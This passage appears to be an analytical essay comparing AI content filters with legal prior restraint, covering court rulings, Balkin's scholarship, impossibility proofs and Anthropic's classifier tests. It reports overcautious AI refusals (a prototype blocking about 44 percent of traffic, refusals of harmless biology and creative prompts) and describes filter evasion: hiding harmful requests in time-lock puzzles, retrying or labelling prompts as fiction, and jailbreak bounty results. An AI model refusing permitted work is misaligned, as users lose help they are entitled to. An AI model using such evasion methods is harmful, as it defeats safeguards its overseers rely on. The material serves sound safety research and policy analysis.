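In February 2002, Pennsylvania made internet service providers criminally liable if they failed to block child pornography after an official notice, even when the images were on computers the provider did not control. A federal trial court described how the law worked in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), after twelve days of hearings. Once a judge had issued an order, a provider had five days to comply or face a fine of up to $30,000 and a prison term of up to seven years. But the attorney general's office obtained only one such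 order. Instead, it sent about 470 "informal notices" covering roughly 376 web addresses, and no judge reviewed the notices.

Providers had no practical way to block a single page across a whole network. Some used IP filtering, which stops all traffic to a numeric internet address. Others used DNS filtering, in which the provider's own directory servers do not look up a site's name. Some used both. At least half of all domain names shared a numeric address with fifty or more others, so IP filtering also blocked other sites at the same address. DNS filtering avoided that problem but could block an entire hosting service, because thousands of unrelated people might have pages under one name. URL filtering would have blocked only the individual page. AOL used it on part of its network, but no provider could apply it to everything, and a Verizon engineer put his company's cost "well into seven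 figures".

These methods resemble a crude request filter because the provider checked only the address a customer asked for, not the page that would have come back.

In July 2003, an internet provider called Epix responded to one notice by blocking an IP address shared by more than 15,000 sites. Laura Blain ran two of them, for a community center and a charter school in rural Pennsylvania. Nobody had told her about the block, so she spent eight days looking for the fault, starting with the company that hosted the sites. The community center had just won back its town funding and needed its site to communicate with the officials who controlled that funding. Blain had to buy new hosting for the school.

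An expert for the plaintiffs found that a handful of notices had blocked about 1,190,000 innocent sites. The state was trying to block fewer than 400, so the ratio was about 3,000 to 1. Both sides accepted that the expert's database gave only a rough approximation, and many of the sites counted may have had few visitors. But the true ratio was probably worse, because the total covered only some of the notices and left out more than 500,000 sites that Verizon had blocked on Terra.es, a Spanish host.

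Even so, the overbreadth claim failed. Judge Jan DuBois reasoned that the words of the Act reached only child pornography, which the Constitution does not protect. The Act also did not deter lawful speech, since most owners of blocked sites did not know their sites were blocked. The damage came from the tools that providers used to comply. An AI company can have the same problem if its written policy forbids only a narrow class of weapons instructions but the classifier enforcing it also blocks much legitimate discussion of toxicology. Reading the policy alone would not reveal the overblocking.

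DuBois struck the Act down on another ground. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law that burdens speech to directly serve an important interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Pennsylvania produced no evidence that the blocks had reduced child abuse. Customers of other providers could still reach the images, anyone could get around a block with a free proxy service, and the attorney general's office had not investigated the people who published the material. A less restrictive method also usually worked. In more than 70 cases, investigators had asked a hosting service to remove the images, and it did so every time without affecting any other site. DuBois did not think this could replace blocking entirely, because some hosts would be out of reach or uncooperative.

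The state's best defense was that it had never told providers to use crude methods. DuBois answered that a provider facing prosecution would reasonably choose a method that was quick to carry out and worked for all its customers, so the state was responsible for the result. He relied on *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), which concerned a law requiring cable companies to scramble sexual channels fully or show them only at night. Because scrambling was unreliable, most companies stopped showing the channels for two-thirds of the day, and the Supreme Court attributed that lost programming to the law.

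The blocks also stayed in place after the reasons for them were gone. The Act did not provide for anyone to check later what a blocked address contained, and the office's own 30-day review confirmed only that the block was still working. Of the sites that AOL and Comcast had been told to block, 45 no longer existed by December 2003. Someone could buy an abandoned domain name with no way to learn that a major provider was still blocking it. DuBois agreed with the plaintiffs that this was a prior restraint of the kind in *Near*, since it stopped future content at an address because of what had been there before. He also faulted the Act for letting a judge order a block on probable cause, without hearing from the publisher.

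### Who can turn the filter off

A year earlier, in *United States v. American Library Association, Inc.* (2003), the Supreme Court had accepted filters with large error rates because readers could have them switched off. The case concerned the Children's Internet Protection Act, which denied federal internet subsidies to public libraries unless they installed software to block obscene images and child pornography, and to keep minors from images harmful to them. The software compared the address of a requested page with lists that commercial companies had sorted into categories. A trial court had struck the law down, and the government appealed. The trial court had found that each program its experts tested wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of web pages, including many that no sensible person would call pornographic.

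The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, though no opinion had a majority. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to a library's ordinary decisions about which books to buy, since most libraries do not stock pornography either. He acknowledged that the software could block harmless pages. A library could reduce the problem by exempting categories such as "Education", "History" and "Medical", or by unblocking particular sites. According to the official summary, the Court thought that the ease of having the filter disabled "dispelled" any remaining concern. The statute, as reproduced in the law course *Internet Law 2006*, allowed library staff to disable the filter for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes".

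Two more justices cast the deciding votes, and both considered how easily an adult could get a page unblocked. Anthony Kennedy wrote that if a librarian would unblock a page or turn off the filter without significant delay when an adult asked, "there is little to this case". He added that if a library could not or would not do so, its patrons could sue over that. Stephen Breyer thought asking a librarian was no great burden, and compared it to waiting for a book from closed stacks.

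The dissenters doubted that the remedy would work. John Paul Stevens pointed out that patrons who cannot see what the filter hides cannot know whether it is worth asking for. He compared the filtering to keeping part of the collection in unmarked, locked rooms. David Souter noted that under the statute staff "may" disable the filter, which left the decision to them. Rehnquist responded to the concern that people would be embarrassed to ask by saying that the Constitution does not guarantee anyone a library visit without embarrassment. None of the justices had data on how often patrons asked or how long they waited, so the ruling rests on a prediction about how librarians would handle requests.

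An unblocking procedure does not change the number of wrongful blocks, but it lowers *c* in the formula, the harm from each one, for people who know about the procedure and use it. It suits a library because adults may lawfully view nearly everything the filter blocks by mistake, and the librarian can see that the person asking is an adult. Unblocking for anyone who asked would defeat the purpose of a filter meant to withhold something that no stranger should have.

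*Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) was more favorable to filters, though the Court was reviewing a criminal law rather than a filtering rule. The Child Online Protection Act made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to minors unless they checked visitors' ages. The Court voted five to four to keep the law on hold. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, proposed filters on family computers as a less restrictive way to protect children, because they restrict speech where someone receives it rather than at the source. Parents could choose whether to install the software, and adults could turn it off without telling a website who they were. Filters would also work on foreign sites, which by one witness's estimate carried 40 percent of the material harmful to minors.

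Kennedy acknowledged that a filter may block harmless material and miss harmful material, according to the Court's summary, which the library news site LISNews reprinted. But the government had to prove that filters were less effective than the law, and it had offered no specific evidence of this. The justices had the findings of a congressional commission, which had scored server-based filters at 7.4 for effectiveness and adult identification checks at 5.9. These scores were ratings rather than measured error rates, and the ruling contains no count of wrongly blocked pages. Breyer, now in dissent, objected that filters already existed when Congress acted, so calling them an alternative meant saying that Congress should have done nothing. He added that they cost money and depended on parents to use them.

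*Ashcroft* is weaker authority than it used to be. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, so Texas did not have to show that less restrictive methods, such as filtering at home, were inadequate. *Ashcroft* still shows that judges will tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy in a filter that the user controls. The Pennsylvania blocks were at the other extreme, since neither the user nor the site's owner had any control and usually neither knew that the filter existed.

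### The European rulings

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries and is not part of the European Union, dealt with a case much like Pennsylvania's in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). In June 2009 a Turkish criminal court ordered a block on a website that it believed insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The site was hosted on Google Sites, a free service. The telecommunications authority told the court that the only technical way to carry out the order was to block all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. Yıldırım, a doctoral student with no connection to the offending site, lost access to the academic work he kept on the same service. He asked the Turkish court to lift the block on his own pages, and it refused. He still could not reach them in 2012, a year after prosecutors dropped the original case.

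The judges in Strasbourg found unanimously that Turkey had violated Yıldırım's freedom of expression. They referred only to large quantities of information and did not count the blocked sites, so the ruling has no figure comparable to the 3,000 to 1 in Pennsylvania. They objected mainly to how the Turkish authorities had made the decision. Turkish law did not require the Turkish court to consider whether blocking the whole service was necessary or how it would affect everyone else, and the court had taken the authority's word about the technology. Nobody had asked Google to remove the one site. Under the judgment, restraint before publication can be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but it needs a legal framework with tight control over its scope and effective review by a court. A workable way for Yıldırım to get his own pages unblocked would have helped meet that requirement.

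The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a filter that examines content rather than addresses in *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM* (2011). SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing copyrighted songs. A Belgian court ordered Scarlet to make such sharing impossible. To comply, Scarlet would have had to scan all its customers' traffic for music files, indefinitely and at its own expense, and block the transfers that infringed copyright.

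The Court of Justice ruled that EU law forbids such an order. National authorities may not impose general monitoring duties on providers, and the Court found that the cost and complexity of the system would infringe Scarlet's freedom to run its business. The scanning would also involve collecting users' internet addresses, which are personal data. After raising these objections, the Court turned to overblocking and said that the system "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content, because the copyright exceptions that can make a transfer lawful vary by country, and some authors give their work away. Nobody had installed the filter, so the Court had no figures for its error rate or the number of users affected. The possibility of wrongful blocks was enough when combined with the other objections. Customers could not have switched the scanning off, but the Court did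 not base its decision on that.

Eleven years later, the same court accepted a duty that in practice requires filtering. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, platforms such as YouTube are liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul that duty as a form of preventive censorship. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the judges agreed with Poland on much of the argument. A platform that receives enormous numbers of uploads can comply only with automatic filters, they said, and screening before publication restricts freedom of expression. (YouTube receives more than 500 hours of video every minute, by the figures in *Moody*.)

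The Court still upheld the directive because of its safeguards. Platforms have to act only on works for which the rights holder has given them the necessary information. They cannot be required to block an upload if they would have to assess for themselves whether it is illegal, which protects uploads such as parodies and reviews when software cannot tell whether they are lawful. The directive also says that cooperation between platforms and rights holders must not lead to the removal of lawful uploads. The Court read this as an outcome that must be achieved, so it ruled out filters that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content. Users must also have access to a court and to a quick complaint procedure in which a person reviews the decision.

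The Court of Justice took a stricter view of unblocking than Rehnquist did in the American library case. Rehnquist treated easy unblocking as an answer to overblocking, while the Court required the filter to meet a standard of accuracy first and treated complaints as an additional protection against the remaining mistakes. But the Court did not say how accurate a filter has to be. Every automatic filter blocks some lawful uploads, so a literal duty of result would forbid them all. The Court plainly did not mean that, and national courts have to find a workable standard themselves.

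European and American judges also weighed different interests. In *Scarlet*, the court considered the customers' privacy and the provider's business alongside free expression. The American judges dealt mainly with speech, though DuBois also held that Pennsylvania's law unconstitutionally affected commerce between states. American judges looked harder at whether a restriction achieved anything and whether the government had proved it. DuBois struck down the Pennsylvania law largely for lack of evidence that it had reduced abuse, whereas the rulings in *Yıldırım* and *Scarlet* did not depend on such evidence.

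The EU and the United States differ most in how they treat private companies. Under the EU directive, a user whose video a platform wrongly blocks has rights against the platform. In the United States, the platform may have a constitutional right to block the video. The Supreme Court said in *Moody* that choosing what to show in a main feed is protected editorial activity, and that Texas could not override those choices to correct what it saw as political bias. It is also unclear whether a state can require platforms to give reasons for their decisions. One appeals court thought that making platforms explain "millions of [decisions] per day" would probably violate the First Amendment, and another replied that they need only "scale up" a complaint process they already had. The Supreme Court left that question to the lower courts. The Constitution might therefore prevent an American legislature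 from requiring a safeguard that helped the European filter survive a legal challenge.

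## Whether the reasoning against prior restraint applies to AI filters

None of those rulings concerned a chatbot, so applying their reasoning to AI filters is arguing by analogy. An analogy can suggest where a filter is likely to go wrong, but it can't show whether the filter does, or how often. For each reason to carry over, the fact that made it true of licensers must also be true of filters. Emerson, for example, thought licensers suppressed too much partly because their careers depended on finding things to suppress. Classifiers don't have careers, so this reason doesn't apply to AI unless something else pushes filters to suppress too much.

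Disputes about the doctrine also apply to the analogy. Scordato argued that the usual reasons for treating prior restraint as worse than later punishment are logically incoherent even in law. But a designer can use a single sound reason without accepting the whole doctrine.

### From carrying speech to composing it

In 2014, the law professor Jack Balkin published an influential article on digital prior restraint, which later appeared in Japanese as *言論規制* (Balkin, 2017). He started from the Pentagon Papers, arguing that an injunction was worth seeking in 1971 because newspapers took time to print and Ellsberg could not send electronic copies around the world. The Obama administration did not seek an injunction when WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables in 2010.

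A government that can't easily stop a speaker can put pressure on the companies that carry the speech, such as internet providers, search engines and payment services. It can also seize a site's domain name, as US officials did to the hip-hop site Dajaz1 on suspicion of copyright infringement. They kept the site offline for a year, then returned the name for lack of grounds to prosecute. The artists themselves had supplied the suspect links. Balkin counts filtering among these methods, and argues that when the aim is to cover everything cheaply, blocking too much is part of the design. *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem* (Llansó, 2020) also compares automated filters that check users' uploads to prior restraint.

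Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, concedes that digital prior restraint is not technically identical to the classic kind. Companies remove some material only after it has appeared, and the people doing the blocking work for private firms that want to avoid liability. His constitutional concerns also don't extend to a filter that an AI company adopts voluntarily, because there is no state action.

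In July 2026, SpeechMap, a project that records which requests AI models refuse, extended the idea in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*. The companies in Balkin's account block what a person has already written, but the post places the restraint earlier, when a model declines to help with the writing. An essay refused at that stage may never exist, even as a draft. Part of the argument rests on the US government's role in setting the filters of Anthropic's Fable 5, which is a separate question from how filters work. The post was itself drafted with an AI model, apparently Fable 5. That supports the claim that people now compose with these tools, and it also shows that the model will help someone argue against its own filters.

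### A predicted answer and an actual one

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers sent OpenAI's o4-mini model the question "How do I hunt down a human?" through Microsoft's Azure service. Azure returned an error message saying that the prompt had triggered its content policy, and the model produced no output. The question came from a collection of unsafe test prompts, but a stalker, a novelist or somebody trying to find a lost brother might also ask it. The model might have refused, asked what the user meant or explained how to search public records.

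Suppose 100 people type that sentence with nothing else in the conversation, and that without a filter the model would write 95 harmless answers and 5 dangerous ones. A request filter receives 100 identical inputs, so it must either block them all, 95 of them wrongly, or pass them all and miss the 5. Better training would not help, because nothing in the inputs shows which ones would lead to dangerous answers. An output filter receives 100 different texts and could, in principle, block only the dangerous ones.

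Let *r* be the share of answers to a given request that would be dangerous. As before, *h* is the harm that a correct block prevents and *c* is the damage from a wrongful block. Blocking the request is worthwhile only if *rh* exceeds (1 − *r*)*c*. When *r* is 5 percent, a dangerous answer has to do more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongful block to justify blocking the request. This test is close to Learned Hand's, but it applies to a question instead of a publication.

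Dangerous answers cluster in a few subjects, so a request's subject is an easy way to predict them. A request filter tuned to miss very little will therefore tend to flag whole topics. According to SpeechMap, reporters at The Verge and NBC News found that Fable 5's filters at launch reacted to questions about how mRNA vaccines work and what mitochondria are, though no plausible answer to the mitochondria question could hurt anyone.

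AI systems can refuse harmless requests because of their wording as well as their subject. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content". OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. These are only a handful of prompts, and a refusal notice does not show whether the request or the answer set off the filter.

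An English licenser could read the manuscript before deciding whether to allow it. A request filter acts before the AI system has produced any output, so it is more like a licenser who sees only the title page, or like the Minnesota judge whose order covered issues that Near had not yet written.

An output filter avoids much of that guesswork but has drawbacks. The model first has to write the dangerous text, which uses computing time and leaves the company with something it must guard or delete. The filter has to check people's private answers as well as their questions. If it cuts an answer off partway, the fragment can be worse than nothing, because someone who receives only the first four of five steps for treating a chemical burn may not know that one is missing.

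The contrast can also reverse. If a user pastes in a finished essay and asks for a light edit, the request filter receives the whole essay, while the output filter checks only the model's edited version.

### Testing the other reasons

The objection that prior restraint is too broad readily applies to AI filters, because request and output filters both check innocent exchanges along with harmful ones. An innocent user barely notices the check, whereas a printer had to take each manuscript to an official. But filters make mistakes, and using two changes how often. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 1 in 100 harmless exchanges and catches 90 in 100 harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either filter can block on its own, the pair wrongly blocks about 2 in 100 harmless exchanges and catches 99 in 100 harmful ones. If both must agree, the pair wrongly blocks only 1 in 10,000 harmless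 exchanges but catches 81 in 100 harmful ones. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same exchanges, so the two arrangements would differ less than this.

Later enforcement is narrower, although the flags that prompt an account review often come from the same automatic checks on everybody.

Blasi's objection to judging speech before anyone can see its effects applies to both request filters and output filters. A complete recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asked for it, but the words alone are usually not enough to judge dual-use material. Later enforcement should have the advantage of seeing the effects, but an AI company seldom learns what a user did with an answer, even when its reviewers can read many conversations.

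The objection to delay mostly does not apply to AI filters. A licenser could take days or months, but a filter usually takes moments, and a wait that short is more an irritation than a loss of speech.

The other half of the complaint still applies to AI filters. Under a licensing system, speakers must wait until the official acts, which Balkin calls putting "the burden of inertia" on them. A user who is wrongly blocked has to take the next step too. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* reports that some refused prompts went through when retried, and others when a note was added that the content was fictional. That is a light burden, but a filter that is so easy to get past may not stop a determined attacker either. Applying for verified access is a heavier burden, and it could bring back delays as long as those under licensing.

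The incentives are harder to judge. Software doesn't get bored, resent its work or need a record of suppression. Balkin nevertheless thinks that the tendency to block too much is greater when private parties or automatic filters hold the power. He reasons that if a government threatens the company running the filter with liability for what strangers say, the company loses little by turning a few of them away but could lose a great deal from repeated penalties. An AI company that fears lawsuits or headlines after its filter misses something harmful may reason the same way without any threat from a government.

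But an AI company also has customers, which licensers did not. Customers who meet too many wrongful blocks can leave, and that pressure may be one reason Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter within months of launch. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer request filters, because blocking a request saves the cost of writing an answer that an output filter would then block. In that respect, a request filter is closer than an output filter to Emerson's "stroke of the pen".

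A large part of the old complaint against prior restraint was that censorship could go unnoticed, and the internet has made such censorship easier. According to *HLR Free Speech Symposium*, notes from a Harvard Law Review event, the law professor Yochai Benkler described a widely linked post criticizing two American copyright bills. The post vanished from Google's search results for a month because it was on a list of 1,000 links that someone had reported as infringing. Its author needed weeks to work out what had happened.

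Chatbot refusals are more visible than this. SpeechMap acknowledges that a refusal "announces itself", and that anyone with access to a model can map what it refuses. But users may still not learn the cause, and when a weaker model answers instead, a small label may be the only sign of the switch. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, adds in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that refusals come in many forms and may confuse users.

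When an output filter blocks an answer, the company can keep it, and a reviewer can read it and decide whether the block was a mistake. When a request filter blocks a question, the company has only the question. To find out whether the answer would have been harmless, someone has to generate it afterwards, and the model may not write the same thing twice. Mistakes by request filters are therefore harder to count. The user can't check the blocked text in either case.

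The main advantage of advance control was certainty, since a printer with a license knew what was safe to print. AI filters don't give users that certainty. An answer that passes today doesn't protect the user from an account review next week, and a refusal rarely states a rule that the user could follow. Request filters should be somewhat more predictable than output filters, because the same words in the same context ought to get the same score, while an output filter's decision also depends on how the model happens to phrase its answer.

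Balkin adds a reason that Emerson did not treat separately: people who must seek permission have to identify themselves, which makes them easier to find and punish. Verified access also requires users to identify themselves. Even an ordinary account ties a name or payment card to questions that the user may never have meant to publish, so the worry may apply more strongly to chatbot users than to printers, who intended to address the public.

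### Objections to the comparison

After a refusal, users can still write the text themselves or try another model. SpeechMap calls the effect "not a ban but a tax", because a refusal makes one topic more laborious than others. Suppose an essay takes two hours with a model's help and five without it. If the model refuses, someone willing to spend six hours will still write the essay, but someone willing to spend only three will not. In general, a refusal prevents the essays that people would consider worth the effort with the model's help but not without it. How many essays that includes is an empirical question, and the number will change as people come to rely more on these tools.

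SpeechMap also argues that English licensing stopped people only from printing, not from talking, and that they rightly objected anyway. It calls the parallel exact, which goes too far. In 1670 no press in England could lawfully print a book that the licenser had refused, whereas someone refused by one chatbot can ask another within seconds. The parallel would be closer if every model refused the same things. The choice is already smaller than it looks because, as the Oversight Board points out, an underlying model that refuses to engage in political criticism may suppress that expression in every product built on it.

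The objection also supports both sides, because easy access to the same help elsewhere lowers both *c* and *h*. A filter is most defensible where only the harmless material is easy to find. For example, the nurse can look up the symptoms of ricin poisoning in a textbook, but the textbook will not explain how to produce ricin in quantity.

A different objection is that the company is the speaker. Courts have not settled whether AI output is legally speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that much of it is, and Salib describes a growing body of scholarship on whose speech it would be. If the output is the company's speech, a refusal may be protected editorial activity, like a platform's choices about its main feed in *Moody*.

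In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin sees no special danger in holding a newspaper responsible for its reporters' words, because the paper has its own interest in defending them. He does see a danger when a company controls the speech of strangers. This distinction suggests treating the two kinds of filter differently. An output filter checks what the company's own model has written, so it looks more like an editor correcting a reporter, while a request filter acts on a stranger's words. The newspaper comparison is still weak for both, since no company has much reason to defend one answer among millions.

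*Machine Manipulation*, a law review article about social media platforms, offers another reply, arguing that a platform that hands editorial decisions to AI gives up control over them and so has a weaker claim to protection. This argument seems less persuasive for a filter whose policy and threshold the company chose than for a feed that learns by itself what holds people's attention. Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, expects First Amendment rights to benefit mostly companies when their interests in free speech conflict with those of users. So the objection may well defeat a user's lawsuit, but it does not show that the filter works well.

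The last objection is that an answer generated on demand is unlike a manuscript, because nobody has worked on it or chosen its words, and there is nothing to suppress until the model writes it. A writer in the Columbia Journalism Review compared machine-generated text with the draft of the article they were writing, and was not convinced that the machine-generated text deserved the same constitutional protection.

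The objection is right about many exchanges. A nurse who asks about ricin is a reader looking for information, and the closer legal comparison is the library case, where the court cared about how easily a patron could get a page unblocked. Other exchanges are closer to authorship, such as when someone brings an argument, notes and half a draft and wants help finishing it. A refusal then interferes with that person's own expression, though it leaves the draft intact. Filters that act on topics treat both kinds of exchange the same way.

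### Which reasons carry over

| Reason | Request filter | Output filter | Later enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of review | Yes | Yes | Partly, where automatic flags start the review |
| Judgment in the abstract | Yes, for both the words and their effect | Mainly for the effect | For the effect, if nobody learns of it |
| Delay | Hardly, unless the user must apply for access | Slightly, while the system holds text back | No, for answers already delivered |
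| Incentives to overblock | Needs measuring | Needs measuring | Needs measuring |
| Hidden decisions | Partly: the refusal shows, but no answer exists to review | Partly: the refusal shows, and the company can review the answer | Partly: the company has a record, but outsiders do not |
| Loss of certainty | Yes, though results should be fairly consistent | Yes, and results vary with the model's wording | Yes, if the rules are vague |

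The last row lists a loss because filters give up the certainty that a license offered.

The objection to judging speech in the abstract separates the two filters most clearly. It favors filtering outputs, because a request filter has to judge an answer before it exists. How much this matters depends on how many harmless answers a request filter prevents and whether an output filter recognizes the dangerous ones. Any incentive to block too much could show up in how companies change their thresholds after complaints and after incidents. The size of the burden on users depends on how many give up when a model refuses.

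A request filter is still useful when nearly every possible answer to a request would be dangerous. In that case, *r* is close to 1, and predicting whether the answer will be dangerous is almost as accurate as checking it. Blocking the request also prevents the dangerous text from being generated at all.

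## What proofs and controlled tests show about request and output filters

Researchers have used two methods to study how much a request filter loses by acting before there is an answer. Some have proved theorems about what any filter of a certain kind can do in the worst case. Others have built filters, paid people to attack them and counted the failures. The theorems apply even to filters that nobody has built yet, but they are little guide to ordinary traffic. The counts are more concrete but apply only to the prompts and models tested.

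### A puzzle that a fast filter cannot open

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, any request filter much faster than the model it guards must fail. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can open a time-lock puzzle without a key by doing a set amount of computing, but nobody can open it much sooner.

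The standard version works by repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. To open the puzzle, the receiver squares *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, squares that, and so on *k* times. The solution is

**r^(2^k) mod n**

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The sender knows *p* and *q*, so they can take a shortcut by dividing 2^*k* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and raising *r* to the power of the remainder.

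Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77, and let *r* be 2 and *k* be 10. The receiver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender divides 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and immediately reaches the same answer by computing 2^4. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the primes. In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle with a 616-digit *n* and about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years.

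In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The disguise works because the locked puzzle looks like random digits, and any source of varied, natural prompts also involves random choices. The researchers construct a model that detects the disguise, takes the time to open the puzzle and answers the request inside. This model almost always behaves normally on ordinary prompts. A filter with far less computing time can't open the puzzle, and Ball and colleagues proved that it also can't tell the disguised prompts from innocent ones.

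If a filter cannot tell disguised requests from innocent prompts, it has to block nearly the same share of each. Changing its threshold then reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A filter that stopped 90 percent of the disguised requests would also stop about 90 percent of the innocent prompts, and one that blocked only 1 percent of the innocent prompts would miss about 99 percent of the disguised requests.

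The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles have to exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. Innocent prompts must vary enough that a puzzle can be hidden in one. The filter must let most of them through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. Its designers may try prompts on the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals.

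The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from a class that Gluch taught at MIT, write that if the model takes *T* steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about *T*^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model that takes a million steps would defeat filters that take fewer than a thousand. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of the paper, argue that this matches practice, because companies use small filters to save time and money. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading chatbots. But the theorem doesn't give the value of ε, so we can't tell whether it covers a filter a tenth as large as its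 model.

Ball and colleagues also proved stronger versions. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no practical filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one that runs longer than the model. Another version covers filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them, but it requires a hidden signal that survives the rewriting.

### What a worst case leaves out

The constructed model is the easiest part of the proof to attack, since no company would deliberately build a model that solves puzzles to find harmful requests. Ball and colleagues concede that its behavior may be contrived, but answer that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one counterexample rules out a guarantee. They also point out that weaknesses that once looked artificial have caused real damage. In 2016 a thief used one to take more than $60 million from smart contracts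 on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a filter will always work, but it doesn't show how often one will fail. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that it does not show that an arbitrary model already in use can be broken, because the model in the proof is a new wrapper built around an honest one. Mathematicians can also prove that no program shrinks every possible file without losing information, yet compression programs work well on ordinary documents, which are a small and predictable part of all possible files. A filter's everyday error rates likewise depend on what people send and which model they send it to, and the theorem accounts for neither.

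In their revised paper, Ball and colleagues conclude that companies must devote at least as much computing to safety as to capability. This goes further than their proof, which shows that a filter much weaker than the model can fail, but not that an equally powerful filter would succeed or that a somewhat weaker one would fail on real traffic.

In Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters, the filter receives both the request and the answer, and may run for longer than the model. They grant that an output filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, so for this theorem they assume instead that harm is hard to judge. They represent harm by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, such as what happens after somebody acts on the answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude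 certain clients.

On that assumption, Ball and colleagues proved that for any safe model, there is a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones. The harmful answer contains a locked puzzle that the outside world, unlike the filter, has time to open. They conclude that the only sure way to judge an answer's harm is "to execute it in the world". Blasi objected to prior restraint for a similar reason, as he thought judges could assess speech better after seeing its effects.

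The request theorem applies even if the answer would be obviously harmful, while the output theorem applies only to harm that no efficient filter could detect. An expert can usually recognize detailed instructions for producing a poison, so for that kind of harm the proofs restrict output filters less than fast request filters. For subtly bad advice, neither kind of filter is guaranteed to work.

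### Anthropic's first classifiers

In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of a request filter and an output filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. They started with what they called a constitution, which listed forbidden topics and permitted ones, such as common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. A language model wrote example requests and answers from both lists. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples to add variety, then trained the filters on them.

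The list of permitted topics helped the classifiers catch harmful material as well as avoid flagging harmless material. Including examples from the list improved detection by more than 40 percent, probably because the classifiers learned to separate harmful from harmless material more precisely. Legislatures often write exceptions into a law to keep it from reaching too far, and here the exceptions also made the rule more effective against what it prohibits.

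The request filter classifies the whole prompt once, while the output filter estimates at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. In training, the researchers penalized the output filter at every token for any gap between its estimate and the correct label for the whole answer. They gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest one so far, because the system can't reverse a decision to stop an answer. If the scores run 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer ends at the third token, even though the score would have dropped to 0.2 at the fourth.

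Sharma and colleagues accepted a less accurate output filter so that users could read answers as the model wrote them. Another design classified finished answers more accurately but was harder to run on unfinished text. A filter that stops an answer partway can also act too late. In a test on about 10,000 answers to attack prompts, harmful information appeared before the cutoff in 117 cases, or 1.17 percent.

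To test an early version of the system, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. By Anthropic's estimate, 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. No single method got all ten answers in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

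The researchers then ran a random tenth of these attack prompts against different combinations of safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted one.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Successes per 1,000 attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 16% | 160 |
| Safety training | About 14% | 140 |
| Safety training and request filter | 2% | 20 |
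| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% | 5 |

Per 1,000 prompts, the request filter stopped 120 of the 140 attacks that had beaten safety training, and the output filter stopped 15 of the remaining 20. The request filter ran first, so the output filter was tested only on attacks that the request filter had missed. These counts therefore don't show that the request filter is stronger. A fair comparison would need the success rate with the output filter alone.

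The success rate against a model with no safeguards is also oddly low. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the testers changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get them past the filters, so that even a willing model gave less useful answers. The 14 percent is therefore a poor guide to how well safety training works alone. In a separate set of attacks on chemistry topics, 86 percent succeeded against a model with only safety training, and fewer than 5 percent succeeded once Anthropic added filters designed for chemistry.

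The prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai. Very few people use a consumer chatbot to look for weapons information, so nearly all of those refusals must have been mistaken. An improved version refused about 1.74 percent and stopped a larger share of the same attacks, although nobody had yet designed attacks specifically against it.

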